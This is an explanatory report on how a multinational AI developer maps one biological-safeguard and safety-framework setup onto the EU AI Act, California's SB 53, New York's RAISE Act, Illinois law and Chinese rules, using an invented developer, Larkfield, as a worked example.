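# How multinational AI developers comply with differing biological safeguard rules in one deployed model

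## Biological safeguards and the laws that govern them

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a developer trains on a very large body of text and other data, and that people use for many unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The European Union's AI Act tests whether a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The developer deploys the model by making it available to others, whether through a chat application, through a programming interface on which other companies build, or by releasing the weights, the numerical parameters that training has adjusted. Unless the developer releases the weights, they stay on servers it controls, and users in Paris, Albany and Sacramento commonly send their questions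 to the same model. The developer therefore has to make one model comply with the laws of several legislatures at once.

### Why biological misuse gets separate treatment

Most of the laws group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the term CBRN. Within this group, biology has drawn particular attention. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which states guard closely and no chatbot can supply. A pathogen can spread from a small release, and much of the equipment is ordinary in legitimate laboratories. Lack of skill is a good part of what stops an attacker, and technical advice could in principle make up for some of it. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) list biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the catastrophic risks that advanced systems could pose.

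Biological knowledge that could be misused also serves vaccine research, diagnostics and undergraduate teaching, so a developer cannot simply remove biology from the model. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that repeats a passage from a standard textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the passage looks alarming, but one that works out why a particular experiment keeps failing may provide considerable uplift.

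California's definition of catastrophic risk does not use the word "uplift", but it includes a similar idea. It covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, and it excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. It is less clear how far this exclusion extends, though it fits a textbook passage much better than tailored troubleshooting.

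### What the safeguards consist of

Biological safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping someone make or use a biological weapon. Four of them recur.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so copies of those weights carry the refusals too. Late in training, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it is likely to decline such requests. Users still find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away.

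Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller than the main one, that check requests and answers. An input classifier scores a request for signs of weapons work before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. The developer chooses the score at which the system blocks. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also blocks more virologists, and no setting eliminates both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

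Account checks establish who is asking. They range from a verified email address or payment card to proof that a customer works at a recognised research institution. The most developed checks support trusted access, in which the developer releases a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users or organisations.

Monitoring examines many messages together. If a user splits a forbidden question into twenty innocuous ones, all twenty may pass every classifier, but automated tools and human reviewers can sometimes detect the pattern in the account's history. The developer can then suspend the account or alert the authorities.

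Developers combine these measures because they fail in different ways. A safeguard configuration is the set of measures applied to a given group of users. A verified pharmaceutical company may be subject to a more lenient classifier than an anonymous user of the free application, even though both use the same model weights. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring all run outside the model, so a developer can vary them by customer or country without retraining it. Refusal training is much harder to vary. Once a developer has published the weights, it has little control over any of the four measures.

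A developer's safety framework connects its safeguards to the dangers they address. It states how the developer assesses severe risks, which capability levels trigger which safeguards, and who decides on release. A typical entry would set a level, such as "able to give substantial help to someone with basic laboratory training", and list what must be in place before a model at that level is released to the public. Large developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. California's legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but made reporting mandatory because, it found, not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

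### The regimes

The EU AI Act, a regulation of the European Parliament and the Council, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the Commission's enforcement powers as requests for information, access to models and recalls. Article 101 of the Act also lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

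Developers can use the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show compliance with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories of the chapter and says that Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still satisfy the Act by other adequate means. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests a gap analysis against the Code and warns that such a developer may face more requests for information.

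California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models above a compute threshold, though most of its duties apply only to those with large revenues. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU cap for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million.

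New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, administers the act. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A week later, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

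Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. From 1 January 2028, it must have a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security supervises compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same penalties as New York, $1 million and then $3 million, and only the Attorney General can enforce them.

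Lawyers describe the three state laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Each description fits part of the work. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly word for word the same in all three states, so one biological risk assessment can serve for all of them. But the portals, fees, reporting deadlines and audits differ, and a compliance team will spend much of its time on those.

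As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts so far to override them. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors proposed in November that more protective state laws remain in force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the legal position could change quickly.

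China's main instrument is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and a provider whose service could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures set no fines of their own, but authorities can suspend a service and punish violations under other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law (up to 10 million yuan since January 2026) and the Personal Information Protection Law (up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover). The Measures concentrate on unlawful content and do not define a category of catastrophic risk, so they address biological misuse only indirectly.

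### Prescribing a safeguard, a process or disclosure

A legislature concerned about biological misuse of AI can constrain developers to different degrees. It can prescribe a specific safeguard, such as requiring every developer to run an output classifier that blocks instructions for enhancing a pathogen. It can require developers to assess the biological risk, decide what level is acceptable, and apply whatever measures bring the model below that level. Or it can let developers decide what to do and require only that they disclose it to the public or a regulator.

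When a company deploys one model under several regulators, the potential for conflict depends on whether the laws prescribe specific safeguards, require a process, or require disclosure. Two prescriptions can contradict each other, and then no single configuration is lawful everywhere. Process duties seldom conflict, since a developer can usually run one process thorough enough for the most demanding authority. Disclosure duties conflict mainly over timing and over what may stay secret.

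The Western laws mostly require process and disclosure. Under Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises it, a signatory may proceed with development and deployment only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory writes the acceptance criteria itself, but it must justify them and build in safety margins. This process requirement is strong because an honest assessment can block a release. The Code also comes closer than any other Western text to specifying a filter. Its commitment on safety mitigations mentions filtering, monitoring, refusal training and phased access, which are most of the safeguards described above, but Measure 5.1 offers these only as examples of appropriate mitigations. A signatory that ran no classifier would not breach the Code by that fact alone, though it would struggle to persuade the AI Office that its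 biological risk was acceptable.

In California, section 22757.12(a)(3) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" in light of its own assessments. The clause names no mitigation and sets no minimum, but another part of the section requires the developer to comply with what it has published or face the $1 million penalty. A developer that promises an output classifier for biological requests in its framework is therefore legally required to use one. The obvious weakness of this design is that a developer can limit its obligations by promising little, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk only partly fixes this.

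New York's counterpart, section 1421, covers the same ten topics. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of them, while California's law uses only "describes" and "approaches". METR reads this as requiring a more detailed framework, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' frameworks as identical. METR's reading fits the wording better, since "in detail" ought to add something, but how much it adds will depend on how DIGIT applies the section, which it has not yet done. Under either reading, a developer would at most have to write more about its classifier for New York, but would not have to change it.

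Illinois adds an annual audit. METR notes that it checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework. The auditor does not judge whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak biological filter could pass if it described the filter honestly and operated it as described.

China's rules are more prescriptive. Before filing, providers test against a national standard that sets a minimum rate at which a service must refuse a bank of test questions. The standard therefore regulates the model's behaviour as well as the company's procedures.

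One well-built set of biological safeguards can in principle satisfy all the Western regimes, which differ mostly in their definitions of risk, outside checks, reporting deadlines and publication rules. The states count only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the EU's definition of systemic risk has no such minimum and includes harmful manipulation. Illinois calls for an outside audit of the developer's compliance, and the Code calls for outside evaluation of the model. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. The states require developers to publish the framework on a website, whereas under the Code they send the full text to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

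A regulator that can demand access to a model and order its recall can in practice decide how good a filter has to be, even where the law leaves that open. The Commission has held those powers for only a few months, and a firm decision from it on one developer's biological classifier would work much like a rule for the others.

The compliance work follows from all this as a series of decisions, in roughly this order:

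1. Which laws reach the model, and which company in the group answers for it.
2. Which part of the safety framework meets each legal duty, and where nothing does yet.
3. Which biological tests to run, so that several regulators can rely on one set of results.
4. Whether all users get the same safeguard configuration or some regions get their own.
5. Whether to delay or withhold the model in any market, and whether China needs a separate one.
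6. What to publish about the biological findings, and what to redact.
7. Who keeps the filings accurate after release, and which events oblige them to report.

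## Finding which laws apply to the model and which company answers

Larkfield is an invented developer whose group earned $2 billion last year. It offers one model in the EU, California and New York. Training the model took 3 × 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Larkfield's biological tests cannot rule out that the model helps novices make a known biological agent. Which laws apply depends mainly on how much computation went into the model, how much the group earned, and where the company builds or offers the model. The test result has almost no bearing on this, but it will shape most of the compliance work.

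### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, which Larkfield's model also exceeds.

Developers commonly estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, which is Larkfield's figure.

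Operations used in later training also count toward the total. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. SB 53 uses nearly the same words. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that a model produces for use in training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The first run alone is below the states' threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it. A company whose pre-training and post-training teams keep separate records could easily miss that it has crossed the threshold.

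The state laws can also apply to a company months before it launches its first large model. California's law covers developers that have begun training a model above the threshold, as Kodama and Chen note, and New York's definition includes computing power that the developer "intends to use".

Buying AI from another company, as Larkfield's customers do, does not by itself make a business a frontier developer, according to the National Law Review, though fine-tuning calls for a closer look. New York's definition covers only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, which few customers that adapt a model will do. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which would be 10^26 operations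 for Larkfield's model.

### Revenue and territory

Both state laws set two tiers of duties, as Davis Polk describes for New York. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. Larkfield counts as large because its revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The EU has no revenue test, so even a start-up has systemic-risk duties if its model was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

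New York's law counts the developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which include any person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $80 million in sales therefore counts as large if its parent sells $40 billion of advertising. The law does not count the revenue of a minority investor without control, though lawyers may disagree about whether an investor with board seats and vetoes has control.

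Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer's status can change on 1 January. A developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 will be a large frontier developer on the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

The laws differ in territorial reach. The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so offering a chat application to New Yorkers is enough for it to apply. A developer that blocked every user in the state could still be subject to the act if engineers in Manhattan helped to train the model. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. SB 53's definitions have no comparable territorial test, and a company that offers a model to Californians should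 assume that the law applies. Illinois law would also apply to a model launched across the United States.

### The Commission's power to designate or exempt

The Commission can depart from the threshold of 10^25 operations in either direction. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it, so a small model with unusual skill in biology could qualify. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users.

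A provider above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Kodama and Chen call the result a waiver. Larkfield is unlikely to get one, because it would have to explain why a model that may help novices make a biological agent poses no systemic risk.

Both states define a frontier model by compute alone. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

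### A smaller variant that only the EU covers

Suppose Larkfield trains a smaller variant from scratch using 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the EU threshold and half the states' threshold.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | Above $500 million, with affiliates | Above $500 million, with affiliates |
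| Main model, 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered, heavier duties | Covered, heavier duties |
| Variant, 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Larkfield remains a large frontier developer because of its main model, so its framework and registration duties continue. But neither state requires a transparency report on the variant. If Larkfield had trained only the variant and planned nothing larger, neither state law would apply to it, despite its $2 billion in revenue.

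This result is somewhat concerning for biological risk because compute is a rough proxy for capability. A small model trained heavily on biology papers might provide more uplift than a larger general one. Of the three laws, only the EU's would then require Larkfield to assess the variant.

Which thresholds the variant crosses also depends on how Larkfield makes it. If Larkfield prunes the main model's weights and trains what remains, the compute from the original run probably counts, which would put the variant above every threshold from the start. If the main model writes training data for the variant (distillation), the compute spent writing that data counts in the EU, but the state definitions do not mention it. If Larkfield keeps improving the variant, more than another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning will take it over the states' threshold. Larkfield therefore has to keep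 a running total of compute for each model.

Out-of-date summaries can also cause errors. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original December 2025 version of the act, which the March 2026 amendments repealed and replaced in full. Under the original version, a distilled model was a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, and a "large developer" was one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. A compliance officer who relied on this summary could prepare New York filings for a distilled variant that the final act does not cover.

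Brief news reports can omit details that affect which duties apply. The Paypers, for example, defines large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, without mentioning compute or affiliates. A small laboratory inside a conglomerate could read that and wrongly conclude that the heavier duties didn't apply to it.

The National Law Review recommends a coverage memorandum that records the model's classification, the computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, connections to New York and any exceptions. The exceptions are narrow and mostly cover academic research at accredited New York universities. A multinational developer can put its EU analysis in the same memorandum, since the analysis under all three laws uses the same training records.

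### Signing the Code or showing other means

Once the EU's systemic-risk duties apply, the provider must show that it meets them, either by signing and following the Code of Practice or by demonstrating what Article 55 of the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

A provider that takes the second route would normally start with the gap analysis the Commission suggests. The Code recommends, for instance, that outside evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. If Larkfield did not sign the Code and gave its evaluators ten business days, it would record the difference and explain why ten were enough, perhaps because the same evaluators had already tested a nearly identical version.

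According to the Commission's guidelines, the reason for the extra information requests is that the AI Office will understand less about how a non-signatory meets its obligations. The office may also ask for access to run its own evaluations at any point in the model's life. It will typically want details of modifications, so a non-signatory that adjusted its refusal training might have to explain the change.

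The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Kodama and Chen still gave Meta as their example of a non-signatory in January 2026. If Meta offers a model above the threshold in the EU, it therefore faces the gap analysis and the extra requests.

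Signing looks easier for Larkfield. The AI Office will ask about its biological results either way, and the Code at least sets out what form the answers should take. Article 101 also directs the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The case for not signing is strongest for a developer whose methods differ substantially from the Code's and who has the staff to defend them.

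### Which company in the group answers

A multinational developer is usually several companies, and the laws do not all apply to the same one. New York's and California's definitions cover the person that trained the model or started training it. The AI Act applies to the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. An American company can therefore train a model for which its European subsidiary is the provider.

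OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 for the models it covers in the United States. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU, responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go both to that board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The framework does not assign responsibility for compliance in New York.

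A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. A developer can avoid this requirement by making a company established in the EU the provider, which also gives the AI Office a company in the EU whose directors have to answer its questions.

If Larkfield copies the arrangement, Larkfield Inc., which trained the model, answers in California and New York, and Larkfield Ireland answers in the EU. This is weak because the engineers, the biological test results and probably the release decision are all in America. If the Irish directors see only a summary, they are responsible for a judgement they could not check. An agreement within the group should give them the full results and the authority to stop a release in the EU.

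A corporate group is unlikely to avoid the state laws by dividing the work among subsidiaries. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which seems to cover two sister companies that each carry out half of a training run.

### Registering in New York

Of the three jurisdictions in the example, only New York requires a large developer to register before operating. The Department of Financial Services has told large frontier developers to register through its portal by 1 January 2027. The developer must set up access, confirm that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submit a disclosure statement.

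The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain:

- every name under which the developer does business
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York State
- its owners
- three contacts, in order, the first of whom handles inquiries from the state

If Larkfield is private, it must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more.

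Each registered developer also pays a share of the state's cost of administering the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says developers must file at least every other year, but in practice they may file much more often. A developer must also renew its statement when ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. For a private company that raises money every few months, a new investor with a 6% stake would probably count as a material change.

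The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that fail to register. But the statute lets DIGIT fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, after notice and a hearing. That is trivial for Larkfield, but the law also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

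DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so anyone can see which companies are missing.

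## Mapping one safety framework onto EU, Californian and New York duties

Once Larkfield knows which laws apply, its compliance team has three sets of duties and probably one safety framework, which its scientists wrote without those laws in mind. A crosswalk is a table that sets each legal duty beside the part of the framework, or of the company's practice, that should meet it. A good crosswalk shows the team which duties the framework already meets, which require better wording in the framework and which nobody has dealt with. An auditor can also use it to trace a line of statute to the engineer who does the work.

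### Splitting the laws and grading the matches

A single sentence of a statute often contains several duties. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics. A developer can fail each of these four duties separately, so the sentence needs up to forty lines in the crosswalk, one for each duty on each topic.

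Some topics have parts of their own. The fifth, for example, covers the use of third parties to assess both "the potential for catastrophic risks" and "the effectiveness of mitigations". A developer that lets outside virologists question the model without its classifiers, but never lets them attack the classifiers, has addressed only the first part.

For each legal duty, the team records the law's exact wording, the framework clause that addresses it, the evidence that staff followed the clause, and the person responsible. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment and keep evidence of how assessments and mitigations informed decisions. For biology, that evidence would include test results, the contract with the outside evaluator, the classifier settings on the release date, and the minutes of the meeting where the release was approved.

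The team then marks the match as full, partial or absent. A full match should mean that the clause covers every element of the duty and that the developer has evidence of following it. A clause without that evidence is a partial match at best, because California and New York both penalise large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks.

Three marks may be too few to distinguish incomplete clauses from vague ones. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) used a four-level rubric to grade SB 53 itself against ten governance principles, and found only "partial or vague" alignment. A clause that covers one of two required things needs an addition, while a clause that covers both too vaguely to check needs rewriting. A team that keeps to three marks can note beside each partial match which fault it has.

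Suppose Larkfield's framework contains the clause "Larkfield may ask outside specialists to test its models for biological risk." California only requires a description of the developer's approach, so the clause is just enough to cover outside testing of the model there. It does not mention outside testing of the safeguards, so it does not cover that. The clause only partly matches the EU duty, because Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluation and the clause merely allows it. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt only if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

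Larkfield could replace the clause with "Before each release, an independent evaluator tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon and whether the safeguards prevent it." If staff do this and keep the evaluator's report, the same wording should work in the EU, California and New York.

### Common text or a regional annex

Writing the common text to the strictest duty works well when meeting that duty also satisfies the others. For example, a company that can report any incident within 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. This approach works less well when the duties differ in kind, such as when one law requires publication on a website and another requires a confidential submission.

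California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, whatever reason the developer had for making the promise. Suppose Larkfield copies the Code's 20 business days for outside evaluators into its common text, then gives them only 18 before an urgent release. It may be able to justify the difference to the AI Office, but it could still be penalised in California for breaking its published promise, even though California never required the 20 days.

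Promises that only one regime requires, and that may need exceptions, belong in a regional annex. The annex should state that it is not part of the framework for the other regimes. Larkfield can use the common text for the biological safety measures it would take anyway, and the annexes for addresses, forms, deadlines and regulator-specific numbers. If the annexes set different biological thresholds or different rules on who may release a model, Larkfield in effect has several frameworks, and its staff will probably follow the wrong one at some point.

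A developer without a framework can start from METR's (2025) public-domain template, which is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and contains sample wording and placeholders. The template draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. The version dated 13 August 2025 predates the signing of SB 53 by about seven weeks, so a developer should check it against the ten state topics before relying on it in America.

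### The legal definitions of harm

The crosswalk starts with the definition of harm because it determines which risks every later line covers. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain".

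California law and the final text from the New York State Senate both define catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on its model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to," more than 50 people or to property damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model", and the model must do one of a few listed things. The one that matters for biology is giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon.

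In California and New York, a risk has to meet four tests: it must reach a set number of casualties or amount of damage, arise from a single incident, involve a material contribution from the model, and involve conduct listed in the law. None of these tests appears in the EU definition, which has its own tests of reach and scale. The Code makes that definition more concrete for CBRN risks, covering both attacks and accidents and including models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could do.

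### OpenAI's framework in the crosswalk

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its longer Safety and Security Framework for the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's "catastrophic risk" and the EU's "systemic risk", so one set of procedures covers both. Its description of CBRN risk follows the one in the EU Code of Practice almost word for word.

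The table compares the published text with ten duties as they apply to biology, and its marks cover only that text. OpenAI's longer EU framework may close some of the European gaps, but confirming a full match would still require evidence from inside the company.

| Subject | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York, where it differs | OpenAI's published text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | Serious effects that can spread at scale; no casualty minimum | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Same | One term for both laws; casualty figure counts deaths only | EU full; both states partial |
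| Threshold | Measurable risk tiers and acceptance criteria | Describe how thresholds are defined and assessed | Describe in detail | Three CBRN tiers with examples | Full in all three |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art model evaluations | Describe assessments; summarise results | Describe in detail | Automated tests, then expert red-teaming; no biological test named | EU and California full; New York partial |
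| Mitigation | Keep risk acceptable; outline measures for each tier | Describe how mitigations follow from assessments | Describe in detail | "Appropriate" measures, none tied to a CBRN tier | California full; EU and New York partial |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Describe use of third parties; disclose their involvement | Describe in detail | Outside experts "may" take part | California full; EU and New York partial |
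| Weight security | Security goal that names the threat actors | Describe protection of unreleased weights | Describe in detail | Encryption, multi-party approval, insider screening; no threat actors named | Both states full; EU partial |
| Publication | Full text to AI Office; public summary if needed | Framework on website; report at release | Same | Framework, model reports and system cards | Full in all three |
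| Updates | Yearly assessment and event triggers | Yearly review; define "substantially modified" | Same | Yearly assessment; "substantially modified" undefined | EU full; both states partial |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | Procedure for meeting "required deadlines" | Full in all three |
| Responsible officer | Clear allocation, including oversight by senior management | Describe internal governance | Describe in detail; file three contacts | Companies named for the EU and California only | EU and California full; New York partial |

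The fault in the harm definition is the easiest to fix. OpenAI's threshold is "greater than 50 fatalities" and does not mention injuries. A biological attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 300 would meet the state definition but not OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that its term includes catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, so a court would probably interpret the term to include injuries. Copying the statute's wording would remove the doubt.

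The gap on mitigation matters more for biology. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it cannot rule that out. If Larkfield adopted the same rule, its inconclusive test result would put its model in OpenAI's second CBRN tier, which covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. But the published framework does not specify which classifiers, account checks or other safeguards would then follow. California's requirement to describe an approach probably permits this omission. Under the Code, a framework should outline the mitigations for each tier, though OpenAI may do that in the longer version.

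The sixth topic in both state laws includes how a developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but OpenAI's nearest passage concerns updates to model reports under the EU rules. This fault in the updates row is easy to miss because OpenAI describes its yearly assessments and changelog in some detail. A developer that retrains a model's refusals or extends its knowledge of virology needs a written test for whether the change is a substantial modification.

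The table shows no failure to comply with California's law in the outside-review row, even though OpenAI says only that it may use outside help. Such a statement can fully meet a duty to describe an approach and still be a weak safeguard, so a compliance team should not use the table's marks to measure biological safety.

### Where New York's final text requires more

New York accounts for six of the partial matches, more than the EU or California, mainly because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still contained the words "in detail" in October 2026. If DIGIT adopts Morrison Foerster's view that California and New York require identical frameworks, New York's partial matches for evaluation, mitigation and outside review will become full matches, and the other three will remain partial.

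A developer does not have to wait for DIGIT to settle this. On mitigation, a sentence such as "we apply safeguards proportionate to the assessed risk" may be enough for California. For New York, the developer would name the safeguards, the biological result that triggers each one, and who can relax them. It could do this without disclosing recipes or classifier settings that would help an attacker, and the longer version would also work in California.

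Someone with technical knowledge may well read a developer's framework. Infobae reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. The state has put together $55 million in donations and capital for the centre. Such reviewers are more likely than a general legal office to question vague paragraphs on biological testing.

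The New York text also differs from California's in smaller ways that need their own lines:

- Both states require summaries every three months of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state in writing, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to it.
- DIGIT can make rules requiring further reporting or publication, and the statute mentions plans for sharing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.
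- New York's 72 hours can start from facts that support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident.

California has additional duties, mostly on whistleblowing. A large developer there must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's act contains no such protections. Larkfield could still offer the same channel to its staff in Manhattan and Dublin, since biologists there may also have concerns to report.

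### Anthropic's framework and the other developers

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, describing a tiered system that covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. By July 2026, its Transparency Hub also listed harmful manipulation. The state definitions of catastrophic risk do not mention manipulation, but the Code requires signatories to assess it. The addition suggests that Anthropic has widened a document first written for California to use it in Europe too.

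Anthropic's compliance framework assesses all four categories of CBRN risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy currently cover chemical and biological weapons production, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. A team that took its CBRN entry from the voluntary policy would therefore leave out the radiological and nuclear categories.

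In the frameworks they published in 2025, other large developers define their biological thresholds in different terms. Amazon's comes closest to the wording of the California and New York laws. Its critical threshold is expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. This is harder to meet than the states' test of a material contribution to mass harm, because a model could contribute materially without enabling an attacker to succeed reliably.

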